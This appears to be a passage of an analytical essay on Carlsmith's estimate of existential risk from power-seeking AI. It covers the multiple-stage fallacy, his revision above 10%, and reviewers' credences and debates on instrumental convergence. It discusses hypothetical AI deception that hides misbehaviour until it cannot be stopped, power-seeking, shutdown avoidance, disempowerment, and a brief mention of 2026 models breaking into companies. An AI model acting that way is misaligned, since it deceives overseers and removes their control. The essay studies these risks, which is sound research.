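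Yudkowsky listed three mistakes that make the product of several stages' probabilities too low. Two of them, which an early commenter suspected in Carlsmith's method, are failing to imagine that the earlier stages have happened and preferring moderate probabilities. The third is forgetting that an outcome may be possible without some of the stages. Yudkowsky later called Carlsmith's 5% an example of this "multiple-stage fallacy".

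Soares had made that charge in detail, arguing that if someone tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each of *n* premises, the product drifts towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the method. Soares's own estimate was 77% using Carlsmith's three-premise version and about 69% using the six-premise one, and he took the difference as a sign that he hadn't fully escaped the fallacy himself.

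The formula doesn't fit Carlsmith's numbers very well. It predicts a much higher total for the shorter argument, but his three-premise version, which he kept consistent with the longer one, also gives about 5%. Its last credence, 20%, replaces three premises whose credences multiply to about 25%, so combining them lowered the number. Part of the reason may be that the short version drops the condition that strong incentives exist.

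Soares also thought that rewording the premises as reasons for hope, as Carlsmith's appendix does, can't counteract the fallacy, because any one of those reasons is enough for safety and moderate credences in them therefore push the chance of survival up. Carlsmith said he meant the rewording to address a different bias, the feeling that it is more responsible to give any claim a low probability.

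Soares suggested an argument in which survival needs several things to go right: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that handles alignment seriously and competently. Moderate credences of 50%, 75% and 60% would give humanity only a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith answered that not all three are strictly necessary, since people might survive even if AGI came within 20 years. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* describes the same contrast between Carlsmith, who requires six conditions for catastrophe, and Soares, who argued in a later essay that any of several would be enough.

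Carlsmith's main defence was that some claims require many things to happen. Someone who predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you should multiply the probabilities. Using very few premises, or estimating the conclusion directly, can hide how much has to go wrong. He thought a good argument should make whatever links its premises a separate premise, and he named timelines as one possible link. Lifland's table does roughly this by replacing a single yes-or-no premise with five periods, each with its own risk.

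Jeff Kaufman, a blogger, defended the method more generally in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Yudkowsky had called his estimate for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that each probability was conditional on the earlier steps going well and that he saw only one plausible route to revival. He admitted that it is really hard to imagine having watched several surprising things happen, which he considered a reason to take such estimates less seriously. The first version of his estimate also listed so many kinds of "other" failure that they added up to 75%, which he later corrected.

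Kaufman pointed out that businesses often predict sales by multiplying the share of customers who complete each step, and that this works better than guessing the final number. One forecaster recalled that the best participants in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, used such breakdowns all the time. But a business can measure how many people complete each step, and tournament forecasters soon find out whether they were right. Carlsmith had neither advantage, so these examples support splitting a question into steps more than they support his credences.

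Two of Yudkowsky's three mistakes have little effect on the timelines premise itself. One is failing to condition on earlier premises, and this premise comes first. Carlsmith could still have made that mistake in the later credences, if he didn't fully imagine a world where APS systems had arrived, let alone one where they had arrived within a decade. The other is ignoring alternative routes to an AI takeover, but almost all of them require that people can build such systems. Alternative routes are a bigger problem for the incentives premise.

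The preference for moderate numbers could have affected the 65%. Soares gave the premise 85%, and the evidence since 2021 favours the higher figure. But using 85% would raise Carlsmith's total only from 5.1% to 6.7%. The criticism is much more serious if the 40% credences for alignment difficulty and disempowerment are also too low. Soares thought, for example, that few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. Carlsmith was sympathetic and considered treating those two outcomes as more closely linked, which would raise the disempowerment credence without changing the timelines premise.

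### Avoiding catastrophe or reaching safety

Lifland made a related complaint in his review of Carlsmith's report. He thought that asking how people might avoid a catastrophe makes it easy to picture one dangerous system, or one group of them, and ask whether someone would stop it. He preferred to ask how the world could reach a state in which nobody would deploy a system that could disempower humanity, much as players of strategy board games aim for a position from which they are confident of winning. In one of his examples, the main developers agree to slow down, use safer AI to watch for dangerous systems, and do a lot of alignment research in the meantime.

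Carlsmith agreed that such a state was important and that he could have emphasised it more. But he thought estimating the chance of a nearly ideal future would bring in too many other subjects, including misuse of obedient AI and risks unrelated to AI. Lifland accepted that those subjects were outside the project, but replied that even someone concerned only with obvious catastrophes needs to know which situations would remain safe.

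This objection makes the arrival date more important to the later premises, because people have to prevent a takeover every year until they reach a stable state. It doesn't challenge the 65% for the timelines premise, which Lifland used himself. Suppose people never reach a stable state, and the risk is 0.5% a year once APS systems exist. The total risk by 2070 would be about 5% if the systems arrived in 2060 and about 18% if they arrived in 2030.

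## Why the estimate rose from 5% to above 10%

Carlsmith abandoned the 5% estimate within a year of making it public. In his Harvard talk of March 2022, he said his estimate was now above 10%. He had raised his numbers "especially for premises two through five", which run from incentives to disempowerment, but hadn't settled on new ones. In May 2022 he added notes to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* repeating that his estimate was above 10%. Neither the talk nor the notes give a new credence for any single premise, and the six credences printed in the report are still those of 2021.

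His remark about premises two to five is therefore the most direct evidence of what changed, and it places most of the change in the premises that follow the timelines premise. Carlsmith raised his estimate before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so he can't have been reacting to that or to GPT-4.

In the talk, he mentioned two other possible influences. He suspected that using so many premises was lowering his answer, an error known as the multiple-stage fallacy. He was also "hazily incorporating" the disagreement among his reviewers, and a few estimates as high as 70% or 80% raise a simple average much more than very low ones reduce it.

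### How much timelines could explain

Raising the timelines credence to 100% while keeping the other five fixed gives a total of only 7.9%, which is the risk given feasibility. The table shows how much this risk would have to grow for the total to reach exactly 10%. One of the last two columns gets there by raising only the alignment difficulty premise, and the other by raising premises 2 to 5 by the same proportion. These are calculations from the 2021 credences, since Carlsmith published no breakdown of his own.

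| Timelines credence | Risk given feasibility needed | Growth from 7.9% | Alignment difficulty, if only it rises from 40% | Growth in each of premises 2 to 5, if they rise equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 15.4% | 95% | 78% | 18% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 58% | 63% | 12% |
| 90% | 11.1% | 41% | 56% | 9% |
| 100% | 10.0% | 27% | 51% | 6% |

To reach 10%, even someone certain of the timelines premise would have to raise alignment difficulty from 40% to about 51%, or make an equivalent change elsewhere. In the top row, where timelines stay at 65%, raising four other premises by the same proportion would take incentives from 80% to 94%, alignment difficulty and disempowerment from 40% to 47%, and high-impact failures from 65% to 77%. Together, these modest increases nearly double the total.

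However, comparing these two figures slightly understates how much of the rise timelines could explain. The 5% covers only futures in which all six premises are true, while the figure above 10% is Carlsmith's overall probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. In 2021 he would have added a percentage point or two for other routes to such a catastrophe, so his overall estimate rose from 6% or 7% to above 10%. If those other routes also required APS systems to be feasible, certainty about the timelines premise would have raised his overall estimate to between about 9.4% and 11%.

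Timelines could therefore have produced the whole rise only if Carlsmith had become almost certain of the premise. That doesn't fit the conclusion of the shorter version of his report, which he posted later, in March 2023. There he called it "more likely than not" that powerful AI agents would become feasible within his lifetime. If his credence had risen to 80%, the same calculation would have given an overall estimate of only about 7.5% to 8.8%.

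### The 92% behind the 5%

Carlsmith explains the change most fully in his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*. Soon after releasing the report, he noticed that his 5% estimate and his 65% for timelines together implied about 92% confidence that there would be no existential catastrophe if APS systems arrived. He then imagined facing one or billions of machines that outstripped people in science, strategy and persuasion, and expected to be "More than 8% scared."

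The timelines premise thus contributed to the revision even if his credence in it hardly moved. A 5% risk had seemed reasonable partly because more than a third of the futures it covered contained no APS systems. When he divided by 65% to exclude those futures, he didn't believe the resulting estimate.

Carlsmith blames the original 5% estimate partly on his gut feelings, which had lagged behind his stated beliefs. When he first heard about AI risk, at a picnic in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. He later took the argument seriously, but it still felt abstract, and for some years he treated that feeling as a sign that he should perhaps be more sceptical. He came to trust the feeling less because he kept feeling surprised by things he had already predicted. In April 2023, for example, researchers described 25 AI agents living in a simulated world. Carlsmith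 felt more inclined to think that he lives in a simulation himself, although a friend had told him months earlier that AI agents would soon live in simulations and he hadn't doubted it.

The essay has a numerical example of how this can make an estimate too low. Suppose someone in 2023 gives an 80% chance that GPT-6, then a hypothetical model, will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the risk of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%, so their estimate today should be 42%. But with the model still far off, they guess that they would put the risk at only 20% after seeing a scary-smart GPT-6, which gives 18% overall. They might then agree that, if the model is scary smart, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe. (Carlsmith sets aside the problem of collecting the payout.) They expect to value the ticket at $20 by then, but when the time comes they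 value it at $50 and have to sell it at a loss.

Fear may be a poor guide. A person with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem much more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't adopt that estimate in advance. Carlsmith calls it a judgement call whether to trust a future reaction. He tends to trust his future self, who will have seen much more of what AI is like, and he accepts that he should do the same if that self turns out to be calmer.

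In 2021 Carlsmith was predicting how he would feel when APS systems arrived, and he had no more data for that prediction than for the 5%. His prediction is a weak reason for anyone else to go above 8%, because it doesn't show why alignment would be harder than he had thought, or why people would fail to contain a trillion-dollar disaster. A reader who expects to be calm when APS systems arrive can reasonably keep the lower number. But any reader can divide their total risk by their probability of APS systems, and someone who puts these at 1% and 90% should check whether they really are 99% confident of safety once the systems exist.

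### When to expect more worry

Carlsmith argues that a rational person can predict which way their credence is likely to move without having to move it now. Only the average of their possible future credences, weighted by how likely each one is, has to equal their present credence.

He illustrates this with an example from Katja Grace, who also led the surveys of AI researchers. You are in a boat on a river and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. After a mile you will see a sign if there is no waterfall. There is an 80% chance that you will see no sign and your estimate will rise to 10%, even though you will probably survive. There is a 20% chance that you will see the sign and your estimate will fall to zero, so the average of your possible future estimates, weighted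 by their probabilities, is still 8%.

Carlsmith's 2021 numbers work the same way. He gave a 65% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070. If he learned that they would be, his risk estimate would rise from 5.1% to 7.9%, and if he learned that they wouldn't, it would fall to zero. The weighted average is still 5.1% (65% × 7.9% + 35% × 0%). He was therefore nearly twice as likely to become more worried as less worried, even if he had made no mistake. His estimate might then fall as the systems proved safe.

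But a person should never think the chance that their credence will later grow *x*-fold is more than 1/*x*, which means at most 50% for doubling and 10% for growing tenfold. If someone at 5% thought they had a 60% chance of ending up at 10%, those futures alone would contribute six percentage points to their expected future credence, which should equal their current 5%.

A rise from 5.1% to 7.9% multiplies the estimate by about 1.54, and the rule allows at most a 65% chance of such a rise. Carlsmith gave the timelines premise the same 65% chance, so evidence of progress in AI capabilities could not have been expected to raise his estimate above 7.9%. To go higher, he needed to learn something worse than he expected about the later premises, or to decide that his original credences in them had been too low.

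Carlsmith's estimate more than doubled, which by this rule he should have thought less than 50% likely in 2021. That alone doesn't prove he made a mistake, since events with a 40% chance happen often. He says he may have seen enough worrying evidence since then to justify the change, but he thinks it may be simpler to admit that he "was just wrong". He also warns against keeping a new estimate low merely to look consistent with an old one.

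The rule is much more demanding for people with very low credences. Carlsmith applies it to Thorstad's earlier risk estimate of one in five million. Someone with that credence should think they have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever seeing evidence that raises it above 0.2%. Thorstad had since called even one in five million too generous. He also doubted that estimating AI risk makes good methodological sense, and Carlsmith suspected this was their larger disagreement. The rule also applies to pessimists. Someone 99.99% sure of catastrophe should think they have no more than a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%.

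The waterfall example also works only if you can't hear how big the waterfall is until you are close. Carlsmith thinks we will probably get some clues about AI in advance, for example from progress in understanding models or from signs of deception. A person who thinks the later premises are unlikely should generally expect those clues to be reassuring. If their worry instead keeps growing by more than news about timelines can explain, their original credences in those premises were probably too low, or the evidence has been worse than they had reason to expect.

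### Bensinger's objection

In an early comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* in 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told Carlsmith that his 5% estimate was too low. He pointed out that it implied 95% confidence that no such disaster would happen by 2070. Bensinger thought the world looked headed for this kind of catastrophe unless something surprising prevented it, and he asked what evidence would raise Carlsmith's estimate if the existing evidence didn't. He also argued that if a claim is true, someone who studies it carefully for a long time shouldn't normally finish about 94% sure that it is false.

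He made an exception for claims that require several unlikely things to happen together. If an urn holds balls of seventeen colours, it isn't a mistake to be about 94% sure that the next ball won't be magenta, even if it turns out to be magenta. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether catastrophe is like drawing one particular colour. Carlsmith treated it more like that in his six premises, while Bensinger saw it as the default outcome.

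Bensinger also worried that people in effective altruism tended to publish estimates that were too low because they didn't want to sound alarmist. He thought at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10% chance that unsolved technical problems with AI would permanently and drastically reduce the value of the future. Another commenter doubted this and offered to bet against it.

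Carlsmith replied that Bensinger's picture of these researchers didn't match his own evidence, at least outside Bensinger's institute. The public estimates he remembered best were lower, with Ord giving 10% by 2100 and two surveys having medians of 5%. He agreed that it is cautious to pay attention to the higher estimates when deciding what to work on, but he didn't want to lower his best guess to seem respectable or raise it to be safe. He expected most of the disagreement to be about the individual premises, and asked Bensinger which ones he would change.

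Part of the gap comes from the timelines premise. Of Carlsmith's 95% confidence that there would be no catastrophe, 35 percentage points came from futures in which APS systems don't become feasible by 2070. Bensinger's objection has more force against the other 60 points, which came from the 65% of futures in which they do. Dividing 60 by 65 gives about 92% confidence of avoiding catastrophe in those futures. Carlsmith later found he couldn't believe that figure, so he moved towards Bensinger, at least on the size of the estimate.

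### Carlsmith's estimate since 2022

In the conclusion he posted in March 2023, Carlsmith again put the risk at "greater than 10%." This time he was estimating the chance that he would live to see humanity permanently and involuntarily disempowered, rather than the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. The difference is probably small, since he had given a 95% chance that such disempowerment would be a catastrophe. In November 2025, in his post on leaving Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, he still stressed that the existential risk from AI was substantial.

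"Above 10%" is a lower bound, and in the 2022 talk Carlsmith said that in some moods he could reach 40% or higher. He gave the figure when APS systems seemed further away. If his overall estimate was 10% and he still gave the timelines premise 65%, his estimate of the risk given feasibility had risen to about 15.4%. If he had raised the timelines premise to 80%, it was about 12.5%.

A reader who accepts his revision and thinks the AI systems of 2026 satisfy the timelines premise should therefore replace the 7.9% with about 12.5% to 15.4%. This range is calculated from exactly 10%, although the revised estimate is "above 10%", and it leaves out both the effect of such systems arriving early and anything researchers have learned about alignment since 2022.

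## How twelve reviewers split on timelines and alignment difficulty

Open Philanthropy asked people with a range of views to review a draft of Carlsmith's report, and twelve allowed it to publish their reviews. A software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist stayed anonymous. Four of the others, Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace, are philosophers. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public in this format.

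Open Philanthropy summarised each section of the report on its review form and asked whether the reviewer found that section persuasive. It then asked for a rough probability for each premise, assuming the earlier ones were true, and for the overall risk by 2070. A footnote explained that if you would rather bet $10,000 on one face of a ten-sided die than on some event, you think the event is less than 10% likely.

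Reviewers had seen Carlsmith's credences in the report, and the form repeated them near the end. This probably moved some answers closer to his. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, accepted Carlsmith's figures for incentives, alignment difficulty and high-impact failures.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Alignment difficulty | Overall risk by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 40% | 0.5% |
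| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 15% | 0.4% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 75% | 65% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 12% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 75% | 30% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 70% | 9% |
| Nate Soares | 85% | 95%, conditioned differently | Over 77% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 50% | 3.5% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 0.1% | 0.00002% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 30% | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 (software engineer) | 90% | 80% | 2% |
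| Anonymous 2 (computer scientist) | Over 99% | Blank | Under 0.001% |
| Carlsmith, for comparison | 65% | 40% | 5% |

Soares sent comments instead of filling in the form. He gave his 95% assuming only that APS systems are feasible, while the other reviewers also assumed strong incentives to build them. He was thinking of his own category of dangerous systems, which he considered broader than Carlsmith's.

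Four reviewers gave the timelines premise a lower probability than Carlsmith's 65%, two gave the same and six gave a higher one. On alignment difficulty, three were below his 40%, one matched it and seven were above it, counting Soares. Most reviewers were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about alignment, but seven of the twelve put the overall risk below his 5%.

Reviewers who gave the timelines premise a high probability didn't reliably estimate high risk. The six who gave it more than 65% include the two with the highest risk estimates in the table and the two with the lowest. Alignment difficulty is a better guide, since all five reviewers who put the risk above 5% gave that premise at least 65%. The exception is Anonymous 1, who gave alignment difficulty 80% but put the total risk at 2%. This reviewer expected people to respond well to early warnings and gave the high-impact failures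 premise 10%.

### Why Carlsmith gave alignment difficulty 40%

Carlsmith had two main reasons for expecting full PS-alignment to be very hard. First, developers have to train on something they can measure, and a measure that normally tracks what they want may stop tracking it when a system optimizes hard for it. Second, a system can score well on a measure without caring about it. For example, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but few men try to donate sperm, even though doing so could spread their genes.

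The premise concerns only the easier standard, practical PS-alignment. Carlsmith found it much harder to judge how difficult this standard would be to meet, because he couldn't tell how often operators would keep enough control over a system's abilities and circumstances.

Deception could make an unsafe system look attractive enough to deploy, but Carlsmith called it "a fairly specific behavior". The system would have to care about what happens after deployment, expect to gain enough from it, and fool people who would probably be looking for deception. Even without deception, developers could overestimate their ability to control a very profitable system.

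In his replies in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith gave some weight to a simpler hope, that AI systems might mostly do what people train them to do. He guessed that he and Soares disagreed more about how much weight to put on the hopeful answer to each of many questions, such as how easy alignment is and how competently the world will respond, than about any one argument. Soares gave several premises a probability above 90%, while Carlsmith thought there was a serious possibility that they were false.

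### The reviewers' reasons on timelines

Soares gave the fullest case for a high probability. He wrote that fifteen years earlier, people had said AGI was far off because computers couldn't recognise images, play Go or write simple programs. By 2021 AI could do almost all of these things, and sceptics found it hard to name a clear remaining obstacle. He wasn't sure that AGI was close, but he thought he could no longer justify being surprised if it was.

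Carlsmith replied that impressive progress can leave most of a problem unsolved. For example, after more than 50 years of good neuroscience, people might still be less than halfway to emulating a human brain. He also doubted that a lack of named obstacles meant much. Engineers can list the obstacles to very fast interstellar spacecraft because they understand the physics, but nobody understood general intelligence well enough to make such a list.

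Soares named one ability, certain kinds of theorem proving, that he expected AI to gain just before the end. AI has since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. That fits his timeline better than a sceptic's, although AI still hasn't fully automated research.

Aschenbrenner gave 25%, mainly because he thought strategic awareness and long-range planning would be much harder to build than human-level language models. So he expected very capable AI well before APS systems. Carlsmith agreed that human-level language ability didn't imply this kind of planning, but said he was forecasting something more advanced than a language model.

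Garfinkel estimated 30%, and his comments criticized the APS definition more than they argued about dates. Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, but he still gave a 23% chance that APS systems wouldn't be feasible by 2070.

Wallace gave the lowest figure, 10%. He suspected that understanding an AI's goals is closely connected with understanding how to build an APS system at all, and he doubted that people would teach such systems their goals with anything as crude as training data. This view lowers both of his credences, because researchers would first have to solve a hard scientific problem, which would delay APS systems but also help with alignment. Anonymous 1 raised a similar possibility, that developers might need better control over AI decisions to make AI more capable, but still gave timelines 90% and alignment difficulty 80%.

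The success of large language models so far counts against Wallace's view. Developers don't understand in much detail what goes on inside these models, but they have still used them to build agents that plan and act for many hours. Wallace could still be right if the last steps to APS systems require a more detailed understanding.

Some of these forecasts are out of date. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that AGI by 2027 was plausible. Lifland, who gave a 65% probability by 2070, now also expects much earlier dates. He discusses a scenario for the next few years in *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025).

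### The reviewers' reasons on alignment difficulty

In his review for Open Philanthropy, Garfinkel called alignment difficulty his most important disagreement with Carlsmith. His 15% estimate rests largely on doubts about "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will seek power because it helps with so many goals. Carlsmith argued for a particular version of this idea, that if a system that plans and has strategic awareness misbehaves on some inputs because its objectives are wrong, it will very probably also seek power in unintended ways on some inputs.

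Garfinkel responded with the example of a robot whose trainers punish it for anything close to violence and for using the building's only fire exit. In a new building, the robot is still peaceful but uses fire exits, because it learned to avoid only that one door. Its objectives are wrong, but it isn't seeking power. Carlsmith found the example useful and agreed that giving too little weight to a rule about doors doesn't obviously create a reason to gain power.

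Garfinkel's second example is a toy car that can start its engine or leave it off. Nearly every possible goal for the car requires starting the engine, since otherwise it can't go anywhere. But trainers who want the engine off can teach the car this with a little negative feedback. Adding more possible speeds would greatly increase the number of journeys that need the engine, but wouldn't make the training any harder. The number of goals that favour an action may therefore be a poor guide to how hard it is to train a system not to take it.

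He also thought that a personal assistant and a world conqueror behave so differently that ordinary training errors would be unlikely to turn one into the other. Feedback alone would produce a world conqueror only if people kept rewarding visibly worse behaviour, such as clumsy attempts to seize power. Carlsmith was more worried that people would reward systems that behaved well for bad reasons. For example, an AI scientist that wants to learn as much as possible might realise that harming people now would get it shut down, and behave perfectly until nobody could stop it. Garfinkel had some sympathy for the idea that planning makes AI riskier, because dangerous changes could happen unseen, but he wanted much more analysis.

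The two also disagreed about human evolution. People do seek power, but Garfinkel pointed out that violence often helped our ancestors reproduce, whereas AI developers would almost never reward murder. Even so, most people who thought of tearing an acquaintance apart with their hands and teeth to achieve a cherished goal would reject the idea. Garfinkel found it easy to imagine training an AI to reject harmful power grabs in the same way.

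Carlsmith called this one of his main sources of optimism. He wasn't sure the aversion would survive as systems became more capable, or that trainers could define it well enough. For example, an AI trained never to murder anyone might freeze people instead. Developers also want AI systems to do some things that resemble seeking power, such as gathering information, so they can't punish all such behavior.

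Garfinkel summed up his doubt by comparing planes with trousers. Planes crash unless engineers work hard to prevent it. Someone could make trousers explode by filling the pockets with gunpowder, but no sensible way of making them would cause this by accident. He thought it was an open question where an AI that kills everyone falls between these two. Carlsmith liked the comparison and said the outlook would be much better if power-seeking weren't a natural way for APS systems to fail.

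Soares was at the other extreme. He thought alignment didn't have to be extraordinarily hard, only to take longer than the time between the first sufficiently capable system and the first disastrous deployment. He compared hoping alignment would be easy to hoping new code would have no bugs. He also thought developers would deploy systems that looked plainly unsafe. In one of his examples, developers decide it is safer to deploy a dangerous system themselves because a government has copied it and will probably use it even more recklessly next week.

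Carlsmith could imagine that happening, but he disagreed with Soares's prediction that if a system drew up plans to kill everyone, its developers would just retrain it until the plans stopped appearing. Carlsmith expected a much bigger reaction, citing the strong public response to nuclear accidents and self-driving car crashes. For Soares, the alignment difficulty premise therefore depends partly on human competence. Kokotajlo likewise thought that much of the case for optimism relied on early warnings, which might never come in a useful form.

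Aschenbrenner gave the same 40% as Carlsmith but meant something different by it. He thought most of that probability was for systems that were only "subtly misaligned", such as an AI that maximises GDP, properly understood, and neglects opera. He expected governments, companies and other AI systems to stop anything much worse, just as competition restrains China and Amazon. Carlsmith replied that humans also compete with one another, yet chimpanzees are still powerless. Aschenbrenner's disagreement therefore appears in his estimates for later premises, which were 20% for disempowerment and 50% for catastrophe.

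### Thorstad's doubts about power-seeking

Thorstad gave the timelines premise a probability of 75%, higher than Carlsmith's, and the alignment difficulty premise 0.1%. He wanted a more positive argument for instrumental convergence, and he has continued to criticise the idea in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) and in his June 2026 paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*.

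In the 2026 paper, Thorstad separates three claims: that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, that many intelligent agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He calls the third claim "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit". He accepts that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, but he thinks the people who make that argument have mostly defended the first.

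Showing that AI will be somewhat misaligned isn't enough either. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but harmless. Thorstad thinks catastrophe would require a system that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or values something else so much that this value outweighs the harm.

Thorstad then considers how training could produce such a system. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours to run more trials. When Thorstad put the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. In a real experiment, a simple agent that had learned to open chests with keys later collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that a system trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge would misunderstand its task so badly.

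Recent incidents weaken this reply. The Claude models that broke into real companies in 2026 could presumably have explained why unauthorised access is wrong, so knowing what people consider wrong evidently doesn't guarantee good behaviour. But none of these models tried to disempower humanity, so the incidents don't establish the third claim.

Thorstad also criticises a mathematical argument for power-seeking that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Their model has a finite set of states, each with a reward, and an agent that moves between them to collect as much reward as it can. In one example, the agent can enter a large room with several options, enter a smaller room with fewer, or shut down and stay in that state for good. Turner and colleagues proved that, for any list of rewards, at least as many ways of assigning those rewards to the states favour the large room as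 favour the small one, and at least as many favour either room as favour shutting down. They concluded that agents will tend to keep their options open and avoid being switched off.

Thorstad objects that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, and that "power" in it means only being well placed to achieve one's goals, which might be to help humanity or save the whales. He also argues that the problem would be easy to fix. Developers could replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. The theorem would then favour entering Dreamland. If a sensible agent would instead see that all these states are much the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict what it will do.

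His last objection is that shuffled rewards don't show what values an agent is likely to develop. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would make him a robber, but he couldn't easily have grown up with the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible crimes would increase the number of shuffles that would make him a criminal, but it wouldn't make him any more likely to become one. This is close to Garfinkel's point about the toy car.

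The reply depends on training being good at giving AI systems decent values, which is much of what the alignment difficulty premise is about. Also, Thorstad argues only that the leading arguments fail to establish the third claim, and someone could accept that and still give alignment difficulty far more than 0.1%. Carlsmith's premise doesn't require the third claim, only systems that would seek power in unintended ways, possibly on a much smaller scale. Much of Thorstad's case is therefore a better argument against the disempowerment premise, to which he gave 0.5%.

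### Giving everyone Carlsmith's credences

To show how much each premise matters, the table replaces a reviewer's credence in that premise with Carlsmith's and leaves the others unchanged. It covers the ten reviewers who gave usable numbers for the separate premises. It omits Soares, whose main estimate used three premises, and Anonymous 2, who gave no number for alignment difficulty and only upper or lower limits for several other premises. Wallace left the catastrophe premise blank, so the table counts it as 100%.

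| Reviewer | Product of own credences | With timelines at 65% | With alignment difficulty at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 43.5% | 36.8% | 23.2% |
| Lifland | 30.0% | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Levinstein | 11.4% | 9.9% | 7.0% |
| Nanda | 9.0% | 9.0% | 5.1% |
| Tarsney | 3.5% | 4.2% | 2.8% |
| Anonymous 1 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Wallace | 1.7% | 11.1% | 2.3% |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
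| Garfinkel | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | 0.00002% | 0.009% |
| Average | 10.2% | 10.5% | 5.9% |

The product of Kokotajlo's premise probabilities is well below his overall estimate of 65%, partly because he worried that multiplying premises makes the answer too low.

Timelines matter most for Wallace. The change raises his total from 1.7% to 11.1%, and no other reviewer's total crosses Carlsmith's 5%. Although Wallace's original total is low, he thought the risk would be about 17% if APS systems became feasible, more than twice Carlsmith's 7.9%. Aschenbrenner did the same calculation in his review and got about 1.3%. Thorstad's estimate of the risk remains negligible whatever he thinks about timelines.

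If all the reviewers had used Carlsmith's probability for timelines, their average risk estimate would be almost unchanged, because increases for some would cancel decreases for others. Using his probability for alignment difficulty instead would cut the average by more than 40%. Most of that fall comes from Kokotajlo and Lifland, whose high estimates raise the average most. Nanda already agreed with Carlsmith about timelines, and if he had also used Carlsmith's alignment figure, his estimate would match Carlsmith's 5.1%.

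These swaps assume that a reviewer's other credences would stay the same, but Wallace's might change. If APS systems arrived without the scientific understanding he expects, he might put alignment difficulty well above 30%.

### How much of the spread each premise explains

Reviewers with low estimates have little effect on an average. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between 20% and 2% is as large as the gap between 0.2% and 0.02%, because both are tenfold. Logarithms also make it possible to divide the variance, a standard measure of how spread out the totals are, among the six premises, as they did for the reduction in Carlsmith's own total.

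Each reviewer's logged total differs from the group's average by some amount, and their logged credence in each premise differs from the average for that premise. To get a premise's share of the variance in the totals, we multiply these two differences for each reviewer, add up the products, and divide by the sum of the squared differences for the totals. The six shares add up to 100%. A premise gets a large share if the reviewers with low totals also tended to give it low credences.

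| Premise | Share among all ten reviewers | Share without Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Under 1% | 27% |
| Incentives | 9% | 1% |
| Alignment difficulty | 48% | 26% |
| High-impact failures | 6% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | 36% | 23% |
| Catastrophe | Under 1% | 10% |

The first column, which includes all ten reviewers, largely reflects Thorstad's views. In it, alignment difficulty seems to matter enormously and timelines hardly at all. Thorstad alone accounts for about 77% of the variance, because his total is thousands of times lower than anyone else's. He also gave timelines an above-average credence, which cancels most of the tendency among the others for lower credence in timelines to go with lower risk. The gap between his estimate and Garfinkel's 0.4% is far larger on a logarithmic scale than the gap between Garfinkel's and Kokotajlo's, but it matters much less for most practical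 purposes.

Without Thorstad, timelines and alignment difficulty each explain about a quarter of the variance, and the five premises after timelines together explain almost three-quarters. Removing Wallace as well lowers timelines' share to 20% and leaves alignment difficulty at 25%. Adding the rough six-premise numbers from Soares's comments to those of the other nine puts both shares at about 25%.

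These percentages reflect the views of a few reviewers Open Philanthropy picked, not experts in general. The reviewers also wrote at different times. Aschenbrenner dated his review August 2021, while Levinstein's appeared in July 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The share of variance explained by timelines depends heavily on Wallace's, Aschenbrenner's and Garfinkel's low credences. If all three had said 65% and changed nothing else, timelines would explain only about 1% of the remaining variance among the nine. Progress since 2021 has made such low credences harder to defend, so a new round of reviews would probably show less disagreement about whether APS systems are feasible by 2070 and proportionately more about what happens once they are.

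## What the superforecasters' numbers show

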